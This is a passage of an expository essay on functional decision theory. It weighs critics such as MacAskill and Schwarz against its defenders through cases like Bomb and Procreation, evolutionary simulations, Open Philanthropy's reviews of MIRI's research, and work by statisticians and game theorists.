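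Similar methods work for more than one program. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code, and called a stable pair of such programs a "program equilibrium". His programs cooperated only when the other's text was identical to their own, so a single extra space would have prevented cooperation. In 2014 a group that included Christiano, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky removed this weakness. Their basic program cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. By Löb's theorem, two such programs cooperate with each other even if different people wrote them in different ways, so nobody has to decide whether they are "the same algorithm". Neither program cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

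These results hold only under narrow conditions. Each program must have the other's complete and correct code, both programs must be deterministic, and the simplest versions must be able to search through proofs of any length. Versions with limited time exist, but they still need enough time to find the relevant proofs. These conditions aren't met when an AI system deals with a human, or with a rival company's system whose code is secret. The methods are also little help with a predictor who is right 80% of the time for reasons that nobody fully understands.

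The toy versions of FDT can go wrong even when all the code is available. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has much more computing power than the predictor and can work out its forecast. If she proved that box B was full, she could also prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, so she would take both. The predictor can't simulate her, but it can follow this simple argument, so it leaves the box empty. An agent with less computing power might have won the million. Demski acknowledged this failure, but regarded handling such cases as a requirement for a future account of logical counterfactuals, and proposed solving the easier problem of strong predictors first.

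## Whether its agents do better by a neutral measure

An agent who works out her predictor's forecast and gets $1,000 seems to have done worse than a less clever agent who gets $1 million. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to compare whole theories in this way, by how much utility their followers gain. If both sides accepted one measure and FDT did better by it, it would matter much less whether philosophers liked its recommendations. But critics have described cases in which following FDT is disastrous, and they think the measure should count these too.

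### Bomb

The best-known such case is Bomb, from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to predict her choice, and put a bomb in Left only if the prediction was Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases, and left a note saying that she had predicted Right and so planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction, but FDT still recommends taking Left.

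To see why, compare two policies before the predictor has done anything. Let *B* be the amount in dollars that the agent would give up to avoid burning to death. If her function returns "Right", the predictor almost certainly plants a bomb and the agent pays $100. If it returns "Left", the box is almost certainly empty and she takes it for nothing, burning only if the predictor errs. Left is the better policy if

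$$10^{-24}\times B < \$100,\quad\text{that is, if } B<\$10^{26}$$

Someone who would pay $10 billion to avoid such a death loses, on average, a hundred-trillionth of a dollar under the Left policy and about $100 under the Right policy. People take much larger risks for much less than $100 whenever they cross a road. Only an agent who would pay more than $10²⁶ to avoid the death should prefer Right at this stage.

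Now let her read the note and believe it.

| | Expected loss before the prediction | Loss after reading the note |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | *B* ÷ 10²⁴ | *B* |
| Take Right | About $100 | $100 |

Nobody disputes the sums in either column. MacAskill thinks the right-hand column is decisive because of a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and how much utility each act would bring her should choose the act that brings the most. He foresaw the objection that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of a fact about the world. He answered that people do treat their evidence as certain, and that a version of the principle for near-certainty would serve him just as well.

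Demski replied that the complaint is like that of a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. A MIRI employee who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* compared it to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. Both comparisons omit that the agent in front of the boxes can still pay $100 to walk away, whereas the gambler and the passengers have no decision left to make.

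The MIRI employee gave a better example, in which a good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin. She gains $2 if she calls it correctly and owes $1 if she doesn't. Nobody can make her pay, but the predictor pays out only to people he expects would pay him if they lost. An agent who pays when she loses makes 50 cents a toss on average. One who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would back out after losing, so the predictor never pays her and she makes nothing. But whenever the first agent loses, she could keep her dollar by backing out.

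Parfit's hitchhiker, safely in the city, is in the same position. Anyone who thinks he should pay the driver has already given up Guaranteed Payoffs as a universal rule, and has only to decide whether to give it up when doing so means death. But defenders of CDT think he should keep the money, so his case gives them no reason to abandon the rule.

The two sides disagree about whether a plan must be "subgame perfect", game theorists' term for a plan that is best from every point the game could reach, including points the plan itself makes unlikely. Demski described CDT's recommendation in Bomb as the result of imposing this requirement and FDT's as the result of dropping it. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* made a related argument in July 2026, that decision theory becomes partly game theory whenever a predictor forecasts what someone would do in a situation that may never arise.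 FDT then looks irrational in the unusual case where things went wrong, just as a person looks irrational when they carry out a threat that has failed to deter anyone. This explains why taking Left seems odd, but it doesn't show that taking Left is right, since game theorists also disagree about whether rational people carry out such threats.

Each side suspects the other of choosing a misleading example. One of MacAskill's readers thought Bomb exploits people's poor grasp of tiny probabilities, and suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. A reader of Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* thought Newcomb's problem, with its huge gift and its temptation to grab a little extra, exploits childhood lessons about greed.

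The second reader's alternative, as Schwarz reconstructed it, involves only small sums. Alice pays Fred $20 for a job on Monday and on Friday asks for $9 back, though she can't make him return it. She convinces him that on Monday she worked out that FDT recommends returning the money, and was so amused that she paid him $20 instead of $10. If Fred follows FDT, he compares ending up with $11 to ending up with $10, and returns the $9. Most people would presumably keep it. The case has the same structure as the transparent boxes, so intuitions about such cases seem to depend heavily on how they are told.

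### What the simulated agent sees

Wei Dai pointed out, in a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, that the Bomb thought experiment doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If she sees no bomb in Left, she takes Left, so the predictor almost always leaves it empty. If a real agent does find a bomb there, the predictor has made a mistake, and the agent's response to the bomb did not affect the prediction. UDT then recommends Right, as everyone else does.

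Suppose instead that the simulated agent sees the bomb and the note. An agent who sees them then can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is disposed to take Left, she is almost certainly simulated, since the simulated agent always sees a bomb and the real one sees one only once in 10²⁴ cases. She also can't be certain what her act will cause, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply.

Dai nonetheless thought that a version of MacAskill's argument works here. A person who cares only about herself, whether she is real or a simulation, can reason that if she is a simulation she will vanish whatever she does, and that if she is real Left will kill her, so she should take Right. UDT can't accommodate her because it doesn't allow indexical values. Another participant objected that she would have committed herself to Left before opening her eyes. Dai granted this, but could find no answer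 to someone who says that she made no such commitment and still doesn't want to burn. Dai considered this a problem for applying UDT to humans but not to AI systems, because nobody needs to give AI systems indexical values.

MacAskill could avoid the complication by having the predictor work from a brain scan or a theorem instead of a simulation. A defender would then have to claim, as one participant suggested, that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person is itself conscious.

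### What "more utility" means

Yudkowsky and Soares said the main reason to believe FDT is that its agents get more utility, but MacAskill found that they used "more" in at least six ways.

| FDT agents gain more utility ... | The difficulty |
|---|---|
| over their lives | It depends on the world they live in |
| on average, if they face a dilemma repeatedly | It depends on which dilemma, and on who gets to face it |
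| in expectation | Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify the moment from which to calculate it |
| in practice | It depends on the world they live in |
| in fair problems | Nobody has defined these precisely |
| in possible worlds other than their own | EDT and CDT agents also do well in suitably chosen worlds |

The first meaning is the most common. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, whatever decision theory they hold themselves, and that it would be strange to hide the correct theory of rationality from one's children for their own good.

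MacAskill answered that what a parent should hope for depends on what the parent knows. Suppose a predictor who is now dead filled the boxes, and the daughter can't see inside the opaque one. A parent who can't see inside it either should hope she follows FDT or EDT and takes one box, since a daughter who does so is probably rich. A parent who has looked should hope she follows CDT and takes both, since she will get an extra $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. One of his readers disagreed and wanted an FDT daughter in both cases. So even people who care only about the daughter's welfare can still disagree about when to evaluate her choice.

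### Blackmail and Procreation

Schwarz made the same point with a blackmailer who asks for only $1. Let exposure cost the victim $1,000,000, and let the blackmailer write to everyone who would pay and, by mistake, to one in ten million of those who would refuse. Among ten million payers and ten million refusers, with these invented figures, the losses are:

| | Average loss per agent | Average loss per letter received |
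|---|---|---|
| Agents who would pay | $1 | $1 |
| Agents who would refuse | $0.10 | $1,000,000 |

Refusers do ten times better if we count everybody, but a million times worse if we count only people who have received a letter. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz wrote that the second comparison gives an obvious sense in which CDT agents fare better. He agreed that it also makes sense to count the letters that refusers never get. An engineer building an agent to prosper over its lifetime would count them.

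In a January 2019 reply to a reader's comment on that post, Schwarz proposed his own test, which compares the theories' results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. Selfish CDT agents usually win by that test. He added that he couldn't prove his test was more adequate.

He uses his second case, Procreation, to argue that FDT agents can do worse over a whole life. A woman is deciding whether to have a child. She knows that having one would make her miserable, but she would rather be miserable than never have existed. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, she might well not exist, so FDT recommends having the child.

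Suppose that a happy life is worth 100 to her, a miserable one 40, and never existing 0, and let *q* be the probability that her father's choice was the output of the same function. If the function returns "have a child", she gets 40. If it returns "don't", her expected value is 100 × (1 − *q*). FDT therefore recommends having a child, and so being miserable, whenever *q* exceeds 0.6. A CDT agent in her place has no child and gets 100.

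Defenders reply that the two agents don't face the same problem, since only the FDT agent's father shared her theory. If every father had used his child's theory, most CDT agents in this situation would never have been born. Defenders also argue that the FDT agent's father can't have faced exactly her choice, because the story gives her a reason to have a child but doesn't explain his. Schwarz answered that she needs only some reason to believe their choices were the same.

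The first reply is fair, but it requires counting people who don't exist among the losers. FDT does better in Procreation only from a point of view at which it isn't yet settled whether the woman will exist, and she has never occupied that point of view. Those who find it natural to evaluate her choice from there will think that FDT does well, while others will think that it has made a living person miserable for no benefit.

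### Fair problems

No theory does best in every problem. A mind reader could give $1,000,000 to everyone who follows CDT, or fine everyone who follows FDT. The blog post *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues for ignoring such problems because for every being who rewards CDT, we can imagine another who rewards FDT. It also compares the unrestricted set of problems to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method of search or learning beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

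Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claimed only that FDT wins in fair problems, where the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour, not the theory behind it. They counted Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor doesn't care why someone takes one box. They knew the definition needed work. Suppose that someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and fines anyone who acts as the copy does. The fine depends only on behaviour, yet the original FDT agent always pays it, while a CDT agent may avoid it. They thought it would be fairer to test each agent against a copy of itself, but had no general rule for matching problems in this way.

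Schwarz objected that the parties mean different things by "depends on" in the definition of a fair problem. If it means that the agent's behaviour is evidence of the outcome, EDT often does better than FDT. If it means that the outcome would have been different if she had acted differently, a defender of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, since what the agent gets depends partly on the contents of a box that she can't affect. Schwarz could dimly see a reading on which FDT agents do best in many fair problems, but it was one "tailored to FDT". MacAskill also thought the argument begged the question. Defenders of CDT hold that taking both boxes has the higher expected utility, so counting Newcomb's problem as a win for FDT assumes that they are wrong.

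In Schwarz's later case, Newcomb's Revenge, a demon rewards people who would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of a fair problem excludes this case, because the payoff depends on what someone would do in a different problem. Schwarz sees no reason to consider it less fair than the original. If the two problems were equally common and the demons never erred, a committed one-boxer would collect $1,000,000 from the original and $1,000 from Newcomb's Revenge. A committed two-boxer would collect $1,000 and $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more in total.

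One of Schwarz's readers replied that people constantly reward others for being trustworthy, whereas vengeful demons are rare. That is probably true and would favour FDT, but FDT's success would then depend on our surroundings, which could change. Schwarz also doubted that everyday cases of trust are Newcomb problems once we count what real people care about, such as their integrity, their reputation and the other person.

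### Scoring by the prior

In comments on MacAskill's draft, Demski offered a definite measure of a choice, which is the utility an agent can expect from it according to the *prior* (the probabilities that define the problem before she observes anything). By this measure, the best policy in Bomb is to take Left, unless burning is worse than losing $10²⁶. MacAskill found it striking that the 2017 paper never mentioned the measure. Demski conceded that the paper had "dropped the ball" by not giving a simple setting in which the claim is exact, and explained that in its examples, uncertainty about logic makes the prior itself unclear.

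MacAskill also objected to the measure with an example about sandwiches. Someone used to expect that she would prefer avocado to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He argued that, judged by her prior, she should still choose avocado, which is absurd. The objection fails because the measure applies to policies, which can prescribe different acts for different observations. If she was 60% confident of preferring avocado, always choosing avocado has a 60% chance of giving her the one she prefers, while choosing whichever she turns out to prefer is certain to. Following the evidence is therefore also the best policy by her prior. The best policy differs from following the evidence only when something, such as a predictor, responds to what she would do in a situation other than the one she is in.

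Demski had another reason for starting from the prior. Demski thought every decision problem should come with a well-specified way of getting agents into it, its "construction", and that we should score agents on the whole construction. Bomb includes a predictor with a known error rate, so its construction includes the 10²⁴ − 1 agents she predicts correctly. If MacAskill had left out the predictor and described only a box with a bomb in it and another that costs $100, FDT would recommend paying the $100.

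This is the clearest form of the claim that FDT agents do better, and for problems that we can draw as a tree of chances and choices it is true almost by definition, since the theory recommends whichever policy scores highest by the prior and the measure ranks policies by the prior. A defender of CDT can define an equally clear measure, utility given everything the agent knows when she acts, and CDT will win by that one. Demski thought that the two measures weren't on a par, because a CDT agent choosing a theory for later use would often choose FDT, while an FDT agent would keep her own. That is the argument from self-effacement, and critics who give it little weight aren't likely to give it more when it is used to choose between measures.

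A reader of Schwarz's post suggested treating the thought experiments like a programmer's tests. Each would be a program that takes in a strategy and returns a score, so that people could see which theory scores best every time. Schwarz answered that someone still has to decide what counts as passing. He thought FDT had failed every test in his post.

In June 2026, *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* tried to settle this by defining decision theory as the study of which decisions are wise, not of which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. One reader called this definition "tendentious" and a way of defining oneself to victory. The complaint is reasonable, but it applies equally to anyone who builds the prior into the definition of success.

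### Pride, concern for others, and global CDT

Refusing blackmail and cooperating with one's twin seem to benefit an agent, and similar situations must have been common in human evolution. Schwarz agreed that this needs explaining but thought CDT could explain it, because an agent's success depends on what she wants as well as on her decision theory.

In Schwarz's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, both prisoners serve five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish CDT agent confesses. But if she minds her twin's years in prison as much as her own, she considers their combined sentence. If her twin stays silent, they serve two years in total if she does too and ten if she confesses. If her twin confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is never worse and may be much better, so she stays silent.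 Similarly, someone too proud to submit to blackmail would rather ruin both himself and the blackmailer than pay, and a blackmailer who knows this leaves him alone. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build an agent that follows CDT and cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thought such problems practically never arise.

Defenders of FDT object that this changes the problem instead of solving it, because the thought experiments specify what the agent wants and a theory of choice should tell her how to get it. This objection has some force against CDT as an account of rational choice. It has less against Schwarz's claim that the success of cooperative people is no evidence for FDT if a different design produces the same success.

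An example raised under Schwarz's post in 2022 is more awkward for him. Three pilots fly a plane by majority vote. All have the same data, reason alike and want the same thing. Very rarely, a cosmic ray disables one of them, and it is then best to divert to the nearest airport. A pilot's vote makes a difference only if the other two disagree, which means something has gone wrong with one of them. So pilots who follow CDT all vote to divert, and the plane never reaches its destination. EDT recommends voting to carry on. Schwarz found the case perplexing and granted that it seemed to be a Newcomb-type problem that would be fairly easy to set up. Concern for others can't help here, because the pilots already share a goal.

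MacAskill instead proposed leaving people's desires alone and using his global CDT, which assesses acts, characters, rules and anything else by their expected effects. It can therefore favour a cooperative character while counting an act of cooperation as irrational. He denied that this makes any one thing both rational and irrational.

Demski thought that MacAskill had conceded more here than he realised. We can assess, among other things, the output of an agent's algorithm when she is given the Bomb problem. If the predictor runs the same algorithm, then changing that output changes the forecast, and the best output is "Left". FDT would then be right about the output by MacAskill's own standard. MacAskill can accept this and still say that the *act* of taking Left is wrong. His theory then yields both columns of the Bomb table without contradiction, but someone standing in front of the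 boxes can follow only one of them, and MacAskill would have her follow the one about acts.

### An evolutionary test

One way to avoid arguing over definitions is to let agents compete and see which kind survives. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) does this with computer simulations of three games. In each generation the agents play 100 rounds. The program then copies 1% of them, being more likely to pick high scorers, and removes 1%, being more likely to pick low scorers. It also gives another 0.1% a new type at random.

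The first game is a prisoner's dilemma between random pairs from a population of 10,000. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. A third of the agents always cooperate, a third always defect, and a third follow FDT. The constant defectors stand in for CDT agents. Before playing, each agent gets a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperate when the signal indicates another FDT agent and otherwise defect. In the first generation, FDT agents can expect 6.8 a round, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they go on to take over the population.

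When the signal is at most 60% accurate, FDT agents never find cooperation worthwhile, so they behave like defectors and spread no faster. They start to win at around 65%. When defectors begin as a large majority, FDT agents still take over eventually, but only because of the random changes of type. Without these changes, the defectors keep their majority of about nine to one. The random changes push any lopsided population towards equal shares, and Topper reports that FDT agents begin cooperating with one another at about the point where the two types are equally common. From then on, selection increases their share.

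The signal also makes the game unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's own definition, because it reveals an agent's type rather than what she is about to do. FDT agents exploit constant cooperators, who cooperate with everyone, but reward other agents for following FDT. The population includes no agents who give off the FDT signal and then defect, and no CDT agents of the kind Schwarz would build, who care about the other player.

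In the second game, everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and tries to hit two thirds of the average. Some agents guess at random. FDT agents assume that other FDT agents will guess as they do, while Topper's CDT agents leave other CDT agents out of their calculations. With equal numbers of each type, FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right, and CDT agents guess 23.68. The population settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

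Topper acknowledged that this treatment of CDT was rather shallow, but expected a better one to remain imperfect. In fact the advantage disappears. A CDT agent can't influence what other CDT agents guess, but nothing in her theory prevents her from predicting it. If she expects them to reason as she does, both types solve the same equation:

$$x=\tfrac{2}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 50+\tfrac{2}{3}x\right),\quad\text{so } x=20$$

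Everyone who isn't guessing at random then says 20, which is the correct answer, and neither theory does better than the other.

The transparent boxes make a fairer contest because the predictor responds only to what the agent would do. Topper put 10,000 in the larger box and 1,000 in the smaller, and made the predictor 99% accurate. FDT agents average 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910 a round, and CDT agents average 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100. FDT agents take over within 200 generations, even when the population starts with only CDT agents. They took over in three of six further runs with random payoffs and accuracies.

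This result follows arithmetically once the program scores agents on every round, including those where they find the larger box empty. If the program had scored only the rounds where an agent saw both boxes full, CDT agents would have averaged 11,000 and FDT agents 10,000. Schwarz had already granted that selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT, but he still thought its recommendations insane.

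## What other disciplines and other tests have said

Anyone who thinks philosophers were the wrong judges of FDT should be able to suggest better ones. Computer scientists, statisticians and game theorists are the obvious candidates, since they study prediction, causation or agents who respond to one another. Computer scientists have assessed some of MIRI's other theoretical work, while statisticians and game theorists have studied problems close to FDT's.

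### The 2016 reviews

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Its staff found MIRI's research hard to assess, so they asked MIRI for its five most noteworthy results of the previous 18 months and commissioned reviews. Eight reviewers were external (seven computer science professors and a graduate student), and four were Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, including Paul Christiano. A programme officer also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

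Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that would take too long to check. The fifth concerned programs that reason about programs like themselves. None was about decision theory, and the main FDT paper came out a year later, so the reviews are not evidence about FDT. They do show how outside experts cope with this kind of research.

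Open Philanthropy published the reviews of three papers in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had forecast the verdicts in an email beforehand, and he published those forecasts with his reply in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016).

| Paper | Outside reviewers | Advisers, on its promise for AI safety | Soares's forecast for outside reviews |
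|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | One, very favourable | "Fairly typical"; "Less promising than usual" | Good 10%, middling 65%, bad 25% |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Two, both unimpressed | Between "No special claim to relevance" and "Less promising than usual" | Good 20%, middling 60%, bad 20% |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Two, both critical | One or other of the same two ratings | Good 8%, middling 57%, bad 35% |

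The first paper describes software that lets a logical system reason about proofs made in a copy of itself. A program might one day use something like it to check a new version of itself before installing it. The outside reviewer called the results "an important milestone" and guessed that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately. The reviewer added that nobody had tried the method on a real self-updating program. Both advisers respected the work but doubted that future AI systems would reason by proving theorems, so they saw little use for it in AI safety.

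*Inductive Coherence* is about questions such as whether the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7. The answer is fixed, but someone who can't compute it should presumably put the chance at about one in ten. The paper gives an algorithm whose probabilities respect the logical relations between statements and improve as it runs. One outside reviewer objected that the running time grows doubly exponentially, and suspected that no general method could tell how close an early estimate was to the final one. The reviewer, who had looked briefly at two or three other MIRI papers, wrote that their authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". An adviser pointed out that a system could meet the paper's standard and still be dangerous, because it could be certain of something it hadn't proved as long as more computing would eventually correct it.

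The third paper is about predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. One outside reviewer found several gaps in the proof of its main theorem and estimated that an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks. The other thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day or two.

Open Philanthropy concluded that, apart from the first paper, the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Its staff compared the total output to what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the larger grant. They gave anything partly because they distrusted their own assessment, since so few people were clearly qualified to make it. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

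### Soares's reply

Soares accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that the faulty proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor wrote clarifications to fill the gaps. He also agreed with nearly all of the harsher outside review of that paper. On other points, he thought the reviewers had missed something. One had asked why MIRI didn't use a standard forecasting method, which gives more weight to whichever predictors have done best so far. Soares answered that the paper included an example constructed to show that this method fails.

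His main defence was that the second and third papers were interesting mainly when taken together. One gave a way to respect logical relations between claims, and the other a way to learn from patterns in them. The simple methods for these two tasks proved incompatible, and trying to combine them led MIRI to logical induction, the more general method that Demski later used to defend FDT. A reviewer who assesses one paper at a time could easily miss that value.

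In one exchange that bears directly on FDT, an adviser thought that a theory of counterfactual reasoning would help with logical uncertainty, but that a theory of logical uncertainty would not help with counterfactuals. Soares replied that an AI agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against its own copy needs probabilities for statements about what its function returns, even though at least one of those statements is impossible. He therefore considered a theory of logical uncertainty a prerequisite for the account of counterpossibles that FDT lacks. Three years later Demski conceded that logical induction had so far yielded only an evidential kind of conditional. Soares may still be right that a theory of logical uncertainty is necessary, but the adviser was right to doubt that it would be enough.

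MIRI had also warned Open Philanthropy that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If so, a lukewarm review is no evidence of whether it had. But the reviewers could recognise good work on an unfamiliar subject. Soares had given the first paper only a 10% chance of a good outside review because he expected most people not to understand it, and its reviewer understood and admired it. The reviewers also found mistakes that MIRI had not expected. Soares had written that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone found serious technical flaws.

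### The grant of 2017

A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), a major reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a highly regarded machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone as well qualified who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. Its staff were also less worried that a large grant would look like a special endorsement, because they had since made several other grants in the same area.

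This gives some support to Soares's claim that the earlier papers mattered for what they led to. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical overall, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it had become more convinced that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder can reasonably pay for a small chance of a large benefit, while a journal's referees have to decide whether an argument is good enough to print. The two can therefore disagree about the same work without either being mistaken.

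In 2017, an Open Philanthropy staff member explained how far he trusted the computer scientists' lack of interest. He gave MIRI's approach, even if it matured, about a 10% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. He said poor communication might have put reviewers off, but most had described the papers accurately and thoughtfully. AI researchers had also taken up other ideas that MIRI promoted, such as making AI systems accept correction, so they weren't dismissing all of its work.

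He treated philosophers differently. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, and blamed its lack of academic supporters on social dynamics and communication difficulties. He based this view mostly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had evaluated the work seriously. That is some evidence of expert approval, but he didn't name them or report their reasons. He also relied on the absence of good objections, but Schwarz and MacAskill had not yet published theirs.

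### Two statisticians on decision theory

Statisticians who study cause and effect have their own reason to be interested in Newcomb's problem, because they routinely have to separate what an act causes from what is merely correlated with it. For example, they may ask whether a drug cured patients or whether healthier patients were more likely to take it.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers often claim one decision theory outperforms another without saying what that means. His examples are fairly even-handed, since he criticises Joyce for asserting that CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, and Levinstein and Soares for asserting that CDT is wrong about both Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus.

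Sjölander's remedy is to write each problem as a set of equations, each of which computes one variable from its causes and a random term that stands for everything left out. An agent is then one complete set of values for the random terms. He adds a variable for the decision theory an agent follows, which he compares to the variable for the decision function in Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus*. He notes that they had not put their variable into such equations or formally distinguished what the agent believes from what is true. He doesn't include FDT among the theories he evaluates.

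He then defines performance from the point of view of a policy-maker who could make a whole population follow one theory, perhaps through education. The best theory is the one that would give the highest average utility. In Newcomb's problem, a population trained in CDT takes both boxes, and one trained in EDT takes one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the increase in the chance that the predictor forecasts two-boxing when the population follows CDT instead of EDT. With the usual amounts of money,

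$$\text{average under CDT}-\text{average under EDT}=\$1{,}000-\Delta\times\$1{,}000{,}000$$

CDT does better if Δ is below 0.001, and EDT if it is above. If training has no effect on the forecast, Δ is 0 and CDT wins by $1,000. If the forecast follows the training perfectly, Δ is 1 and EDT wins by $999,000.

This result extends easily to FDT. Sjölander assumes that the predictor is equally likely to forecast two-boxing under any two theories that recommend the same act to everyone, so every theory that tells everyone to take one box has the same average payoff as EDT. FDT therefore ties with EDT and beats CDT whenever Δ exceeds 0.001. But Δ measures a *causal* effect. If the predictor made all the forecasts before the policy-maker intervened, training people in FDT would cost each of them $1,000, although an FDT agent would still regard the forecast as depending on her decision function.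 Greene's imagined experiments treat such cases in much the same way. The measure is clear, but a defender of FDT has no reason to accept it as neutral.

Sjölander also considers only agents who act independently of one another, which excludes the twin prisoner's dilemma. His proposal, "personal decision theory", addresses a different problem. Suppose 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% better off not smoking. If CDT agents know only the average effect, as in his definition of CDT, they all smoke and 40% of them choose badly. Under personal decision theory, each agent considers the effect on herself, and everyone who judges it correctly chooses well. Sjölander proves that his theory is the best by his measure if agents' beliefs are correct and the theory affects their utility only through their acts. The second condition fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor responds to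 the agent's theory.

Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, asks instead how a predictor could work. In *When to take one box, when to take two*, he describes a predictor who sorts people by facts such as age and school grades, and uses differences in how often each group takes one box. Such a predictor could exist today and be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. Neal thinks taking both boxes is clearly right in this case.

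He argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate people's thoughts. If the simulated person is conscious, someone facing the boxes can't tell whether she is real or simulated. Suppose she thinks each is equally likely and, even if she is simulated, wants the real person to get the money. Taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she is simulated and loses her $1,000 if she is real. Taking one box is then better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so CDT recommends it.

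FDT's answers would probably match his at both extremes. It recommends one-boxing when the predictor runs a simulation and two-boxing when she bases her prediction only on something like eye colour. The theories are more likely to differ in cases where two people reason alike but neither has predicted the other.

Neal's example of this is a pair of embezzlers, Alice and Sue. Each has arranged for the company to pay the other $1,000,000, and each can secretly replace that payment with $1,000 for herself. Under EDT, Alice treats her own choice as evidence of how people like her behave. Neal calculates that EDT would have her leave the payment alone even if she knew as much about such people as she would from watching several hundred of them, half of whom cooperated. He thinks she should take the $1,000. If embezzlers from one population are paired at random, those who defect get $1,000 more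 on average than those who cooperate.

That comparison is a good argument against cooperating just because the other player loosely resembles you. It works less well for exact copies, because each cooperator's partner then cooperates and each defector's partner defects. Neal considers a version closer to this, in which the embezzlers come from several groups that cooperate at different rates, and each is paired with someone from her own group. He grants that cooperators could then do better on average, but he still recommends defecting because Alice can't control which group she belongs to. A defender of FDT would answer that if the members of her group run the same decision function, she should choose as if she were choosing for all of them.

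### Game theory without fixed opponents

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only her own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is for both players to defect. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed what he called superrationality. He argued that if a symmetric game has one rational choice, all rational players will find it, so each should compare only the outcomes in which everyone chooses alike. Two superrational players therefore cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

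Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, extends the idea to games in which the players' positions differ. He assumes that players would predict each other correctly whatever they chose, so if one had chosen differently, the other's choice might have been different too. He then eliminates outcomes that give a player less than she can guarantee herself. Take a prisoner's dilemma that pays each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player can guarantee herself 1 by defecting, which rules out the two outcomes in which someone gets 0. In the remaining outcomes both players make the same choice, so cooperating guarantees 2. That rules out mutual defection and leaves mutual cooperation.

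The method also works for an asymmetric game from the same paper. One player picks a row and the other a column, and the row player's payoff is listed first.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| E | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| F | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The row player can guarantee herself 5 by choosing F, and the column player can guarantee herself 3 by choosing C. Only three outcomes give both players at least that much: D with A, F with B, and F with C. Among these, D guarantees the row player 6 and A guarantees the column player 8, so only D with A remains, which gives them 6 and 8. The Nash equilibrium, F with C, gives them 5 and 6, so both players do better by Fourny's method.

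Fourny proves that a game has at most one such outcome, and that no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for another. Some games have none. His version also excludes ties and random choices, and assumes perfect prediction. He suggests that it could suit machines that know each other's code.

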